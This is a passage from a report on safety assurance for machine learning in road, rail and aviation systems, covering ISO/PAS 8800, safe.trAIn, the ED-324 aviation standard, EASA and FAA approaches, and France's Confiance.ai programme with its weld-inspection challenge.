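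A more distinctive feature of the draft, the use of "assurance claim points" in Annex B, suggests York's influence. Hawkins and colleagues had proposed these in 2011. To use one, an author marks a place in a GSN diagram and attaches a separate argument for why readers should trust the assumption, inference or evidence there. KI Absicherung did not originate the idea, but learned from experience why such a device is useful. In its trial argument, a claim point on the autoencoder would have required the proof that Valeo's experiment failed to find.

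The headings also use few of the project's own terms. They refer to "output insufficiencies" and "root cause classes", which are close to the language of ISO 21448, rather than to safety concerns, safety contracts or evidence workstreams. Committees often rename concepts, so this is only weak evidence against the project's influence.

The evidence suggests that KI Absicherung helped prepare some of the people who wrote ISO/PAS 8800 by giving them two or three years of practice with the problems the document covers. This is a benefit of a joint project, though it is difficult to measure. No clause in the public text is attributed to the project. Without it, the committee could still have drawn on AMLAS, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, and would probably have produced a document with a similar outline.

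### What did not reach the standard

ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on choosing metrics and thresholds, but developers must supply the values. It gives no error rate at which a pedestrian detector is safe enough. The committee could not have taken one from KI Absicherung, because the project's partners had not agreed on any.

Hawkins's example does not include the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles from which its calculation starts, so readers can't check whether 95 per cent of frames is strict enough. Another requirement allows the detector to report a stop sign in up to 1 per cent of frames that contain none. At 30 frames per second, that would permit a false report about every three seconds. The limit may be reasonable, but the car would be usable only if a later component discarded nearly all of these reports, for instance by waiting for several detections in a row or checking a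 map.

Hawkins then combines his requirements on misses, false reports and position into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. He notes that the developer has to justify that this threshold satisfies all three requirements. This takes some work, since a detector with too many misses could still reach 0.90 if it made very few false reports.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that the older standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 systems. I think this is the most important criticism, because PEGASUS, VVM and KI Absicherung all stopped at the same point. ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a method for building an argument around an error rate, but they still have to work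 out that rate themselves.

Much of the project's technical detail also has no obvious place in the standard. ISO states that the document focuses on machine learning in general, not on specific methods such as deep neural networks, but all the project's tests were on deep neural networks. A standard this general can require evidence that a safety measure works, but it has less room for negative results such as those on the autoencoder and neuron coverage. Engineers who want to avoid repeating these experiments have to find the project's reports and papers.

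### Revision and use

ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised", a decision that the Serbian standards body's copy of the record dates to 10 February 2026. Two proposals for follow-on documents, PAS 8800-1 and PAS 8800-2, were abandoned, the second in March. A new project, ISO 8800-1, has since appeared in the work programme with a registration date of 7 October 2026. It will define the vocabulary for ISO's planned 8800 series. The missing "PAS" in its number suggests that the committee now wants a full International Standard. The committee must convert or withdraw the current document by December 2030, when the six-year limit expires.

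In June 2026 the same working group also began a technical report on how to use the document, which DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. This suggests that developers want more concrete guidance than the principles provide. Safe AI Engineering could contribute results to the report while the committee is still writing it.

The revision may also have to deal with language models, which some manufacturers want to put in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the current text incomplete for this purpose, with only a few short sections on value alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. A system that talks to the driver has no list of correct answers comparable to the one for a stop-sign detector, which is right or wrong about each image.

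Most public evidence of use comes from researchers and consultants:

- *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the document to a network that estimates how much charge is left in a battery.
- *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses it with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for an automated driving function.
- The engineering company ITK presents a case study on distributing power between the wheels in Mobex's *Safety in an AI powered automotive industry*.

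None of these examples is a safety case for a car on sale. Manufacturers rarely publish those, so ISO/PAS 8800 may be in wider use than the public examples suggest. The battery example shows that it is useful well beyond the camera systems the German project worked on. The clearest formal uptake is within ISO itself, where ISO/TS 5083 has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. HORIBA MIRA's *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* announced the technical specification's publication in 2025.

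### Vehicle approval

A manufacturer does not have to follow an ISO document unless a law or a contract requires it. In September 2021, two weeks after registering the project, ISO presented it to GRVA, the United Nations working party that prepares rules for automated vehicles (ISO, 2021). GRVA noted the link with its work on AI and agreed to hear updates. This shows that ISO contacted regulators early, but not that they adopted the document.

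The main vehicle approval rules are older than ISO/PAS 8800, so their original versions could not refer to it. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping dates from 2020 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles from 2022. The EU's AI Act largely leaves vehicles to vehicle approval law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

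A reference to ISO/PAS 8800 in the UN regulation or the EU rules would give the document more weight, but manufacturers can use it without one. Both sets of rules require them to show that an automated system is free of unreasonable risk, and an argument built on ISO/PAS 8800 could be part of that. The approval authority would still have to judge whether the error rates in the argument are low enough, and the document gives no figure to compare them with.

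## Rail and aviation: projects built around certification

A driverless train or an aircraft with a neural network on board can enter service only after an authority has accepted the evidence for its safety. Both sectors have detailed standards for producing such evidence, but those standards were written for conventional software. German rail companies worked on this problem in a publicly funded project, with the national standards body DIN as a partner. In aviation, manufacturers and regulators sat on a joint standards committee and drew on research from several countries.

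### A driverless regional train

The rail project, safe.trAIn, ran from January 2022 to March 2025, three months longer than planned, according to the research organisation Fraunhofer's final report, *safe.trAIn*, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues. Its example was a regional train running with no staff on board, known as Grade of Automation 4 (GoA4). Some metros already run this way, mostly on lines closed to the public. A regional train passes through open country, where a fallen tree or a person may be on the track, so it needs sensors and software that recognise obstacles.

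Methods from road vehicles did not transfer easily to rail. A train takes much longer to stop than a car and cannot steer around obstacles, so its sensors have to detect them from farther away. Weiß and colleagues add that rail regulation is stricter, which makes it a bigger problem that nobody can fully explain a neural network's decisions.

Siemens coordinated the project, and its train-building subsidiary, Siemens Mobility, led the technical work. DIN's *Safe.trAIn* lists several partners from KI Absicherung, including Fraunhofer IKS and the image producer BIT Technology Solutions. It also lists the association of the TÜV inspection companies and the electrical engineering association VDE. The federal economics ministry and the European Union funded the work, but DIN does not give the budget.

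Siemens, the only train maker on the list, worked on safe.trAIn with suppliers, researchers and standards experts. Having no rival train makers involved probably made confidentiality easier to settle, but Siemens's competitors had no part in shaping the method and have less reason to adopt it. The list also includes no rail approval authority. Its only government agency, the Federal Office for Information Security, was an associated partner. The partners therefore had to work out from existing standards what an authority might accept.

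In safe.trAIn, the teams for requirements, test methods, train architecture, simulation and standardisation all worked in the same sprints of several weeks. They began with a simple version of the whole solution and extended it, so a mismatch between the safety argument and the available tests could show up early. In KI Absicherung, by contrast, the partners were still connecting their hazard analysis to their safety concerns in the last six months of the project.

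One such gap appeared at the start, when Fraunhofer collected the partners' existing metrics and sorted them into trustworthiness, explainability and safety performance. Very few dealt with explainability, so Fraunhofer looked for suitable ones using standards, the EU's AI Act and the project's own safety case. The team also checked which of the partners' metrics measured nearly the same thing, because variants of one score are not independent evidence.

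### Following one concern to its evidence

*Landscape of AI safety concerns*, by researchers at Siemens, the Technical University of Munich and Fraunhofer IKS, explains a method for building this kind of safety case, using the driverless train's track detector as an example. The detector is a neural network that marks each pixel of a camera image as "track" or "not track".

Engineers start with a list of safety concerns like KI Absicherung's and keep those that apply. They split each concern into goals and turn every goal into a "verifiable requirement", which the detector or its development process either meets or fails. They then measure and improve the detector until it meets every requirement. The results go into a table that an assessor can filter by concern, component or stage of development.

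One of the concerns is synthetic data, which engineers need because few real images show accidents and other dangerous scenes.

| Step | Synthetic data for the track detector |
|---|---|
| Concern | Results on artificial images may not hold for real ones |
| First goal | The detector performs about equally well on both |
| Requirement | The mean scores on the two sets differ by no more than ε₁ |
| Second goal | The network processes both in a similar way |
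| Requirement | The patterns of neuron activity for the two sets differ by no more than ε₂ |
| Evidence | Both measurements, compared with thresholds fixed beforehand |

The score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that the detector and the correct label both mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If each marks 1,000 pixels and both mark 900 of the same pixels, the union is 1,100 pixels and the IoU is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. If the mean IoU is 0.82 on real images and 0.86 on artificial ones, the difference is 0.04, so the detector passes when ε₁ is 0.05 and fails when it is 0.03.

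The second requirement exists because the first depends heavily on which images the engineers compare. The engineers record how strongly neurons in selected layers respond to each set of images, then calculate the distance between the two distributions. A large distance casts doubt on the artificial images even if the scores agree. This is a sensible extra check, but someone still has to show that the distance predicts mistakes. KI Absicherung's experiment with neuron coverage is a reason for caution about measures of neuron activity.

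The comparison also needs real images of similar scenes, which is a harder problem. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* says that the real and artificial images should match in weather, objects on the track and other properties. Engineers can't meet that condition for accidents, because they made the artificial images to make up for a lack of real ones. They can compare ordinary scenes and assume that the result carries over to rare ones, but the safety case then has to support that assumption.

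The case study leaves ε₁ and ε₂ as symbols and gives no test results. A team of AI, safety and rail experts is supposed to choose the values for each application. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* also warns that fixed thresholds for a single component can create "a false sense of confidence", because their effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. Unlike KI Absicherung's brittleness test, the method requires a minimum absolute score under each listed condition, such as bad weather or dust on the lens.

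Some requirements are met with an argument instead of a measurement. In its risk analysis, the project judged it very unlikely that anyone would design an image to fool the train, so the case study requires only a written, expert-approved justification for leaving out such attacks. Willers and colleagues had found printed patches in the street especially worrying for cars. The different conclusion for trains may be right, but an approval authority would have to accept the risk analysis as well as the tests.

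### The safety case and the virtual test field

The European rail standard EN 50129 already set out a form for safety cases, so the partners could add an argument about AI to an established document. Fraunhofer helped write the operational design domain (ODD) and used goal structuring notation to connect the argument about the AI functions to the one for the whole system. The detector's test results could then support a claim about the train. KI Absicherung could not test this connection because it lacked a complete braking system.

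According to DIN, the partners developed a concept for a complete GoA4 system and validated it in a virtual test field. In a simulation, engineers can place a person on the track at any distance, in any weather, and see whether the train stops. Fraunhofer also developed methods for finding groups of images on which a network performs systematically worse and for recognising scenes unlike the network's training data. The project checked its methods against real scenes using RailSem19, a public set of rail images, and recordings from a test site of the freight railway Havelländische Eisenbahn.

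Images from the virtual test field raise the same concern about synthetic data as those used for the track detector. Weiß and colleagues say that Fraunhofer made a significant contribution to AI that meets the requirements for rail approval. This claim comes from a research institute reporting to its funder and would need confirmation from an approval authority.

### A standards body with its own work package

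DIN managed the work package on standardisation. It began by telling the partners which standards already applied, then looked with them for gaps that a new document could fill. It also set up guest access to the joint AI committee of DIN and its electrical counterpart DKE. Two documents came out of the project:

- **DIN DKE SPEC 99002** (March 2025) defines terms for AI in railway applications.
- **DIN DKE SPEC 99004** (May 2025) provides a taxonomy for describing the ODD of a fully automated rail vehicle. It also describes how to use an ODD during development.

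Fraunhofer proposed the second document and led the work on it. Experts from outside the consortium also took part, many of them through the user groups where the project discussed its interim results.

KI Absicherung's influence on ISO/PAS 8800 is hard to trace, whereas safe.trAIn's two documents clearly came from the project. With DIN as a partner, safe.trAIn published both within two months of its end. The tradeoff was a narrower reach, since a DIN SPEC is a national document that needs less agreement than a full standard. DIN still planned to present both to CLC/TC 9X, the European committee for electrical and electronic rail systems.

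The subjects were also the easier ones. A vocabulary and a taxonomy don't tell a developer how good the track detector must be, but definitions do matter. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* points out that one person labelling images may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track, which makes it harder for the network to learn from the labels.

### The aviation committee

In June 2019 EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and the engineers' association SAE International set up a joint committee on AI, called WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE. Its European chairs come from Airbus and Thales, and its members come from industry, universities and the authorities. Unlike safe.trAIn, it is a standards committee with no research grant or end date. It wants aviation authorities to recognise its main document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, as a means of compliance,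 which would let manufacturers show that the AI meets the relevant rules by following the document.

Aviation's existing software standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), requires developers to trace code back to written requirements and measure how much of the code their tests run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither works for a neural network. Nobody can trace a single numerical weight to a requirement. Because every input passes through all the neurons, one test case reaches 100 per cent coverage. The stricter coverage measure that KI Absicherung's researchers tried didn't help either.

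More testing can't show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough, for the same reason that PEGASUS could not rely on test drives. Engineers commonly interpret the rules for airliners as allowing fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. The aviation industry has long dealt with this problem by controlling how developers write software, and the committee needed an equivalent for functions that a network learns from data.

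The draft standard adds a stage for machine learning between the design of a system and the programming of its software and hardware:

1. Engineers assess how dangerous a failure would be and set requirements for the learned function.
2. They collect data, check its quality and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the model and verify it against the requirements.
4. They transfer it to the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well there. Training takes place on far more powerful machines, and the conversion can subtly change a model's output.
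5. They apply the existing software and hardware standards to the result.

The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. It also goes no higher than level C on aviation's scale of development rigour, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The standard could therefore cover a model that suggests an altitude to a pilot, but not one that lands an airliner on its own.

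### Seven years of drafting

The committee has repeatedly needed more time than it planned:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | The committee starts work, with a first report due in six months |
| April 2021 | It publishes that report, a statement of concerns about existing standards |
| December 2024 | It publishes a taxonomy |
| April 2025 | SAE's first ballot on the draft standard ends with about 1,800 comments |
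| August 2025 | EUROCAE opens the draft to public consultation, with publication planned for June 2026 |
| November 2025 | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refers to the draft in its proposed AI rules |
| June 2026 | EUROCAE's annual report gives the third quarter of 2026 as the new target |

The six-month deadline comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*, and the ballot figures come from the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The new target date in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has passed, but it is unconfirmed whether the first edition has since been published. Under that target, it would appear more than seven years after the committee started.

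Part of the reason is that the committee needs broad agreement. The standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic control, in both Europe and America. The committee has already postponed some subjects. The first edition leaves out human factors and information security, which now have separate subgroups, and a second edition is to cover further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

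### Two regulators

EASA wanted general guidance in place before it approved the first applications. Its first concept paper on machine learning, published in 2021, covered systems that assist people. A second issue in March 2024 added systems that cooperate with people, and a third, proposed in June 2026, would extend the guidance to advanced automation with little or no human intervention, according to EASA (2026).

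This guidance centres on "learning assurance", the planned steps by which developers find and correct errors in the learning process. It requires documented data, tests on independent data sets and evidence that the model handles unfamiliar inputs. EASA also requires explanations, in different forms for the engineers who examine the model and the pilots who use it. Like ED-324, the guidance initially excludes AI at levels A and B and allows only supervised learning that takes place before deployment.

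In November 2025 EASA proposed the first rules, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses as of September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) preferred to learn from individual applications. The aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function. The company submitted a description of the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results. The company and the FAA then recorded the means of compliance they had agreed on in an "issue paper", the FAA's procedure for cases its rules don't yet cover.

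Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a "valuable pathfinder". The project shows that a single company can get evidence for a neural network accepted without a consortium or a new standard. But the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which could presumably supply the correct answer for any test input, and a pedestrian or track detector has no such reference. Other companies also gain little from a case-by-case agreement unless they can read it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both regulators to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI.

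EASA's main concern about ED-324 is that it will arrive too late for the new rules. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. For instance, the agency wants measurements of the model's expected error and of how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. This objection is fundamental because a careful process makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. KI Absicherung's autoencoder shows that a well-motivated technique can fail when tested.

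### Research for the committee and EASA

EASA requires developers to quantify how much worse a model might perform on new data than in their tests, which is especially hard to do. It commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project partly to find practical ways of doing this. MLEAP also studied whether data sets are complete and representative, and how well models withstand disturbances.

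A standard result from statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, indicates the scale of the problem. If a model makes errors on a share *e* of *n* independent test cases, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate is at most

*e* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 10,000 test cases the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 1 per cent supports only the claim that the true rate is at most 2.2 per cent. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million cases. Tighter formulas exist for low error rates, but they also assume that the test cases are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet. It therefore made sense for MLEAP to study generalisation and data quality together.

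The committee also used research that EASA had not commissioned. The French DEEL group (Dependable and Explainable Learning), at the IRT Saint Exupéry research institute in Toulouse, published the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* in 2021. It covered aerospace, rail and cars together, and the much larger French programme Confiance.ai took this approach further. Bezzecchi and colleagues name the white paper as a source for ED-324, along with York's AMLAS method and the American standard UL 4600. They don't list Germany's KIEZ 4.0, a project on certifying AI in aviation.

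*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* presents the process at the core of the standard and reviews the DEEL white paper and EASA's concept paper. This is better evidence of influence than any published for KI Absicherung and ISO/PAS 8800, although it does not show which parts of the standard came from which source.

### What early involvement changed

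EASA has been involved closely enough in the aviation work to affect its content. One of its experts, Françoise Triboulet, belongs to the joint committee, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) advertises a video in which she and two colleagues discuss how the draft corresponds to EASA's concept paper. If the standard and the rules stay aligned, manufacturers will know what evidence EASA expects before they build a system. safe.trAIn's partners had no such assurance, and the authority that eventually assesses a driverless regional train may ask for different evidence.

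EASA's involvement also kept the scope modest. The agency started with systems that help a person and left advanced automation until last, while safe.trAIn began with a train that has no staff. If an approval authority had been among the partners, it would probably have suggested an easier first step, such as a system that warns the driver of obstacles. The partners would have learned less about driverless operation, but they might have ended with a function that an authority was ready to approve.

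The effect on pace is less clear. safe.trAIn took 39 months and the aviation committee has taken more than twice as long, but a vocabulary and a taxonomy are much quicker to agree on than a complete development process for a worldwide industry. Most of the 1,800 comments would have needed answers even if no regulator had taken part.

Timing may matter more than participation. The FAA began its formal work on machine learning around 2022, after the committee had published its statement of concerns. By August 2025 the standard was in its seventh draft, and a preference for judging the finished model rather than the process is hard to accommodate that late. If the FAA does not accept the standard, manufacturers may have to prepare separate evidence for Europe and America, the duplication the joint committee was supposed to prevent.

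## Confiance.ai: a French programme across industries

In January 2021 the French government began funding the DEEL group's cross-industry approach on a much larger scale. The programme, Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for trust), set out to develop one method for engineering AI in critical systems in any industry. The press release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021) puts its budget at €45 million over four years, slightly more than KI Absicherung's. The money came from the state's France 2030 investment plan and from the companies, but the release gives only the total.

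IRT SystemX, a research institute near Paris, led the programme. The institute's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists 13 founding members. Nine were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the research organisations CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. Laboratories and start-ups joined later and brought the total to about 50. According to Morvan's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), the partners spent the first year surveying existing research and tools, then studied use cases, built software and wrote guidelines.

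### Members from different markets

Most members of Confiance.ai could describe a problem in their factories or products without showing it to a direct rival. Renault was the only carmaker among the founders, and Airbus the only maker of airliners. Valeo sells parts to carmakers, and Safran and Thales sell equipment to Airbus. Some members did compete, since Atos and Sopra Steria both sell IT services, and Thales and Safran overlap in aircraft electronics.

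The mix of industries made it easier to share real data. Another carmaker might benefit from knowing how Renault's welds fail, but Airbus would not. Renault supplied photographs of welds from its own production, and outside teams later used them in a public competition. The carmakers in KI Absicherung, by contrast, had worked mainly with artificial images.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. KI Absicherung's partners all worked on pedestrian detection, so they could compare methods and catch one another's mistakes. Confiance.ai began with six use cases, including weld inspection, demand forecasts for liquid air and collision avoidance for drones, and ended with 13. A method that fits all of these has to leave many decisions to each company. An agreement between Renault and Airbus also doesn't give the car industry a common method, because Renault's competitors haven't agreed to it.

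The programme's aims were also in some tension. IRT SystemX calls the results a "digital common good" but also wants them to maintain the technological leadership of French companies. Open-source tools alone can't do much for French leadership, since a German or Chinese manufacturer can download them too. Any French advantage would have to come from more experience using them.

### The end-to-end method

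The steps are conventional. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), written after the programme's first year, lists them as specifying the domain, preparing data, and designing, implementing, evaluating and deploying the algorithm. ISO/PAS 8800 and the draft aviation standard follow a similar sequence. Confiance.ai mainly added guidance and software for each step.

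In *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, Awadid, Robert and Langlois (2024) planned this toolbox with an adapted version of Arcadia, a method for designing complex systems. They treated the toolbox itself as the system to be designed and started with the work that engineers need it for, which was sensible for a programme with 50 partners, many of whom already had a preferred tool.

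Early on, engineers also choose the "trust attributes" that matter for their system, such as robustness or explainability, and a way to measure each. The choice depends on the intended use and the operational design domain (ODD). For example, a weld inspector who has to find the flaw in a photograph needs the AI to point to it, while a forecast of gas demand may need only a reliable error margin.

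The programme also studied assurance cases. According to the software company Obeo, its engineers broke a claim such as "the system is robust" into smaller ones until each was easy to prove or everyone agreed it was true. Agreement is a weak reason to stop breaking a claim down, as KI Absicherung's experience with the autoencoder showed.

### Inspecting Renault's welds

The best-documented use case is the inspection of welds on car bodies. A human operator currently checks the welds, partly for legal reasons, because a bad weld can endanger the people in the car. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes an AI system that would sort photographs of welds into "OK", "KO" (defective) and "unknown". To save work, the operator would check only the welds marked KO or unknown. The system's only dangerous error would therefore be to mark a defective weld OK,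 because the operator would not check it.

The foundation states the safety requirement in two ways: a defective weld must never pass as OK, and such errors must be kept to a minimum. No test can prove that an error will never happen, so engineers need a numerical limit, which the description doesn't give. The operational design domain (ODD) allows the weld to be rotated by up to 10 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. It sets limits on brightness but none on blur. For any photograph outside the ODD, the system must answer "unknown".

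Renault's collection has about 114,000 photographs of 12 types of weld. About 1,600 of them (1.4 per cent) show a defect. Experts labelled some of the photographs and operators labelled others. One reason for the project was that operators judge welds inconsistently, so some of the labels may contain the errors that the AI is supposed to remove.

The programme's tool for this step is DQM, a library of data quality measures. For example, it can check whether photographs are spread across the permitted brightness range as specified, by comparing the number in each band with the expected number. It can also measure how far two data sets differ, which helps when engineers add artificial images.

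**Model.** Another tool, Puncc, offers conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching a guarantee to a model's uncertainty. In a simple version for welds, engineers would run the trained model on *n* defective welds it has not seen and note the lowest "defect score" it gives any of them. The system would then pass only welds that score lower than that. If future defects are like the *n* examples, the chance that the next defective weld passes is at most 1/(*n* + 1).

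The guarantee requires many defective welds, though no assumptions about how the model works. To get the chance down to one in 1,000, engineers have to set aside 999 defective welds, leaving about 600 of Renault's for training and testing. A single defect that is hard to see would push the threshold so low that most good welds would go to the operator. The guarantee no longer holds if a new supplier or a worn machine produces a different kind of defect.

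**Evaluation.** In 2025 the programme's community opened the problem to outside teams as a competition. Its scoring rules, the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, put a cost on each outcome:

| | AI answers "OK" | AI answers "KO" | AI answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good weld | 0.4 | 30 | 20 |
| Defective weld | 3,000 | 26.4 | 41 |

With these costs, passing a weld that has probability *p* of being defective costs 3,000*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average, and answering "unknown" costs 41*p* + 20(1 − *p*). Passing is cheaper only if *p* is below about 0.66 per cent, or one in 150. The average for Renault's collection is 1.4 per cent, so the AI has to find good evidence in each photograph that the weld is sound before passing it. Passing every weld would cost about 42 per weld, sending every weld to the operator would cost about 20, and a perfect system would cost less than 1.

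The overall score, however, only partly reflects these costs. It is a weighted average of six attributes: performance (30 per cent), robustness (25), recognising unsuitable photographs (20), uncertainty (15), and coping with new weld types and with gradual change (5 each). After a revision in June 2025, the main measure of performance and robustness was the F1 score, which counts a missed defect and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas the cost table counts a missed defect as a hundred times worse. A team could therefore pass a few more bad welds and regain the points by recognising blurred photographs. A separate limit on missed defects would have fitted Renault's requirement better. The foundation's quality criteria include explainability, which the operator needs to find the flaw quickly, but the six scored attributes do not.

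The tests don't quite match the ODD either. The organisers rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees, three times the permitted range, but shifted them by at most 20 pixels, a fifth of the permitted distance. A model could do well on the shift test and still fail on a weld within the limits. An end-to-end method is supposed to catch this sort of mismatch.

During operation, the system must detect when its images no longer show the weld clearly. The organisers tested this with real photographs that were too blurred, too dark or partly blocked, and with artificially degraded ones. They gave the real photographs 70 per cent of the weight. They also simulated a camera that slowly deteriorates.

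The European Trustworthy AI Association, which took over the programme's results, reports that the best score rose from 30 to 85 after more than a thousand entries. First prize was €4,000, according to IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025), so the challenge was a cheap way to get many people to work on the problem. On the organisers' scale, answering "unknown" every time earns about 10 points, and a simulated system that misclassifies 2.5 to 5 per cent of welds earns about 90. A score of 85 is therefore real progress but far below what a safety check needs. Part of the rise may come from the revised scoring, if the score of 30 dates from before June.

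The test set was also small. *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* reports about 500 defects among the competition's 22,851 photographs. The organisers kept a fifth of the data for the standard test, so it contained roughly 100 defects. Catching all of them would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a system misses fewer than 3 per cent of defects.

Renault's experience is harder to judge. Its quality managers had been reluctant to use the AI at stations where an operator checks critical welds, even though earlier work had shown that this was feasible. The programme's partners then evaluated the AI's robustness, explainability and monitoring. This was the first time anyone had applied the whole evaluation method. IRT SystemX reports no error rates from the evaluation and doesn't say whether the managers changed their minds.

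Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles, but rain, snow and darkness caused errors. Software that removes raindrops and snowflakes from the images and makes night scenes look like day raised precision above 98 per cent without retraining the counting model. The result is weak evidence for using the method in safety-critical systems, because the company didn't publish the precision without the software and a miscounted bottle is an inventory problem.

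### How much of it is still in use

The programme ended in September 2024, according to the French news site ActuIA. *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (European Trustworthy AI Association, 2025) counts more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools among the programme's outputs. *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (Mangeant, 2025) gives similar numbers and adds 85 scientific publications. Mangeant, of Air Liquide, was the programme's president.

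The association is making the method and tools available under open-source licences, which KI Absicherung's partners did not do with most of their code. It is less clear how many of the tools anyone still works on. In its first year, the association and its predecessor put out about 30 releases. These probably cover fewer than 30 of the 50 tools, since developers usually release the same tool several times.

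DQM, developed by IRT SystemX, Atos and CEA, is one tool that has clearly survived. The company Safenai is now rebuilding it with some money from the European Trustworthy AI Association. The association's *DQM-ML* describes a 2026 pre-release of the second version that still lacked several of the original measures, including the programme's own measure of diversity. *DQM-ML CLI Wrapper*, on PyPI, the public library of Python software, has since reached version 2.0.2.

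The library has few named users. IRT SystemX's *DQM* (2025) lists Naval Group and Valeo as having built it into their engineering methods, but both were founding members of the programme, and the claim comes from the library's developer. The claim is plausible for Valeo, because one of the researchers who wrote the scientific paper on the library, Chaouche, Randon and colleagues' *DQM*, also worked there. Neither case shows that a company outside the programme chose the tool on its merits.

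Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle* (2026) sets out the company's own method and presents Confiance.ai as part of the background. This is good evidence that the programme's work reached engineers at a large manufacturer. But if every member publishes its own version, regulators will again have to understand several methods.

Some members also sell services based on this work. ActuIA mentions compliance tools from Airbus Protect and consulting from Sopra Steria, along with a master's degree at the engineering school CentraleSupélec. Paid services may keep a method in use longer than a free archive would, because the seller has a reason to update it. The methods most urgently need updating for generative AI, which the programme did not address.

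### The European Trustworthy AI Association

While the German projects mostly carried unfinished work over to a new grant, Confiance.ai's partners founded a permanent organisation. Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales ran it as a trial for a year, with support from France 2030, and in September 2025 it became a non-profit association in Brussels. Airbus, Renault and Valeo were not among the six, so no carmaker or aircraft manufacturer led the association when it began, though these three companies may still take part.

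By November 2025 more than 30 organisations had joined, including research laboratories in eight countries and companies in defence, certification and other services. Members share the cost of maintaining the tools, and the association also offers training and expert support. The association does not say how much members pay or how much of its income still comes from public funds, so it is not yet clear whether companies value the results enough to fund them without the state. In 2026 it had a profile on b2match, a site for finding project partners, which suggests it is also looking for European grants.

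For 2026, it planned to recruit members across Europe, add their tools and contribute to standards. Version 2 of DQM is the clearest sign of technical work that year.

### The route into AI Act standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as good data, robustness and human oversight, but leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Participants in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing for the Act, told the European Commission that they need standards and guidance in time.

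Confiance.ai was the technical pillar of a larger French government initiative, which from the start had a separate pillar for standards. The programme's own contribution is harder to identify because other people were responsible for taking French proposals to the standards committees.

Nearly all the evidence for that contribution comes from people who ran the programme. Mangeant counts nine topics "contributed to standards" and six participations in plenary meetings, but does not name the topics or the documents in his slides. IRT SystemX says Confiance.ai actively participated in recommending standards, and Morvan writes that it contributed technically and methodologically. These accounts are believable, since companies such as Thales send many experts to standards committees anyway. But none of them identifies a clause that the programme wrote, and attending a plenary meeting does not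 show that it changed a standard's text.

France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the national AI strategy in a November 2025 report published by Vie publique. According to its passage on trustworthy AI, France has a leading role in several European initiatives, including test facilities and a project on checking compliance with the AI Act. The passage doesn't mention Confiance.ai. Little can be inferred from this omission, because that part of the report covers the strategy's second phase, from 2023, and Confiance.ai started earlier.

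The association may have an easier route into ISO. It appears to qualify as a liaison organisation there because it is a non-profit with members in several countries, whereas a purely French programme would not qualify. It already has a working group that organises contributions to ISO, CEN and CENELEC.

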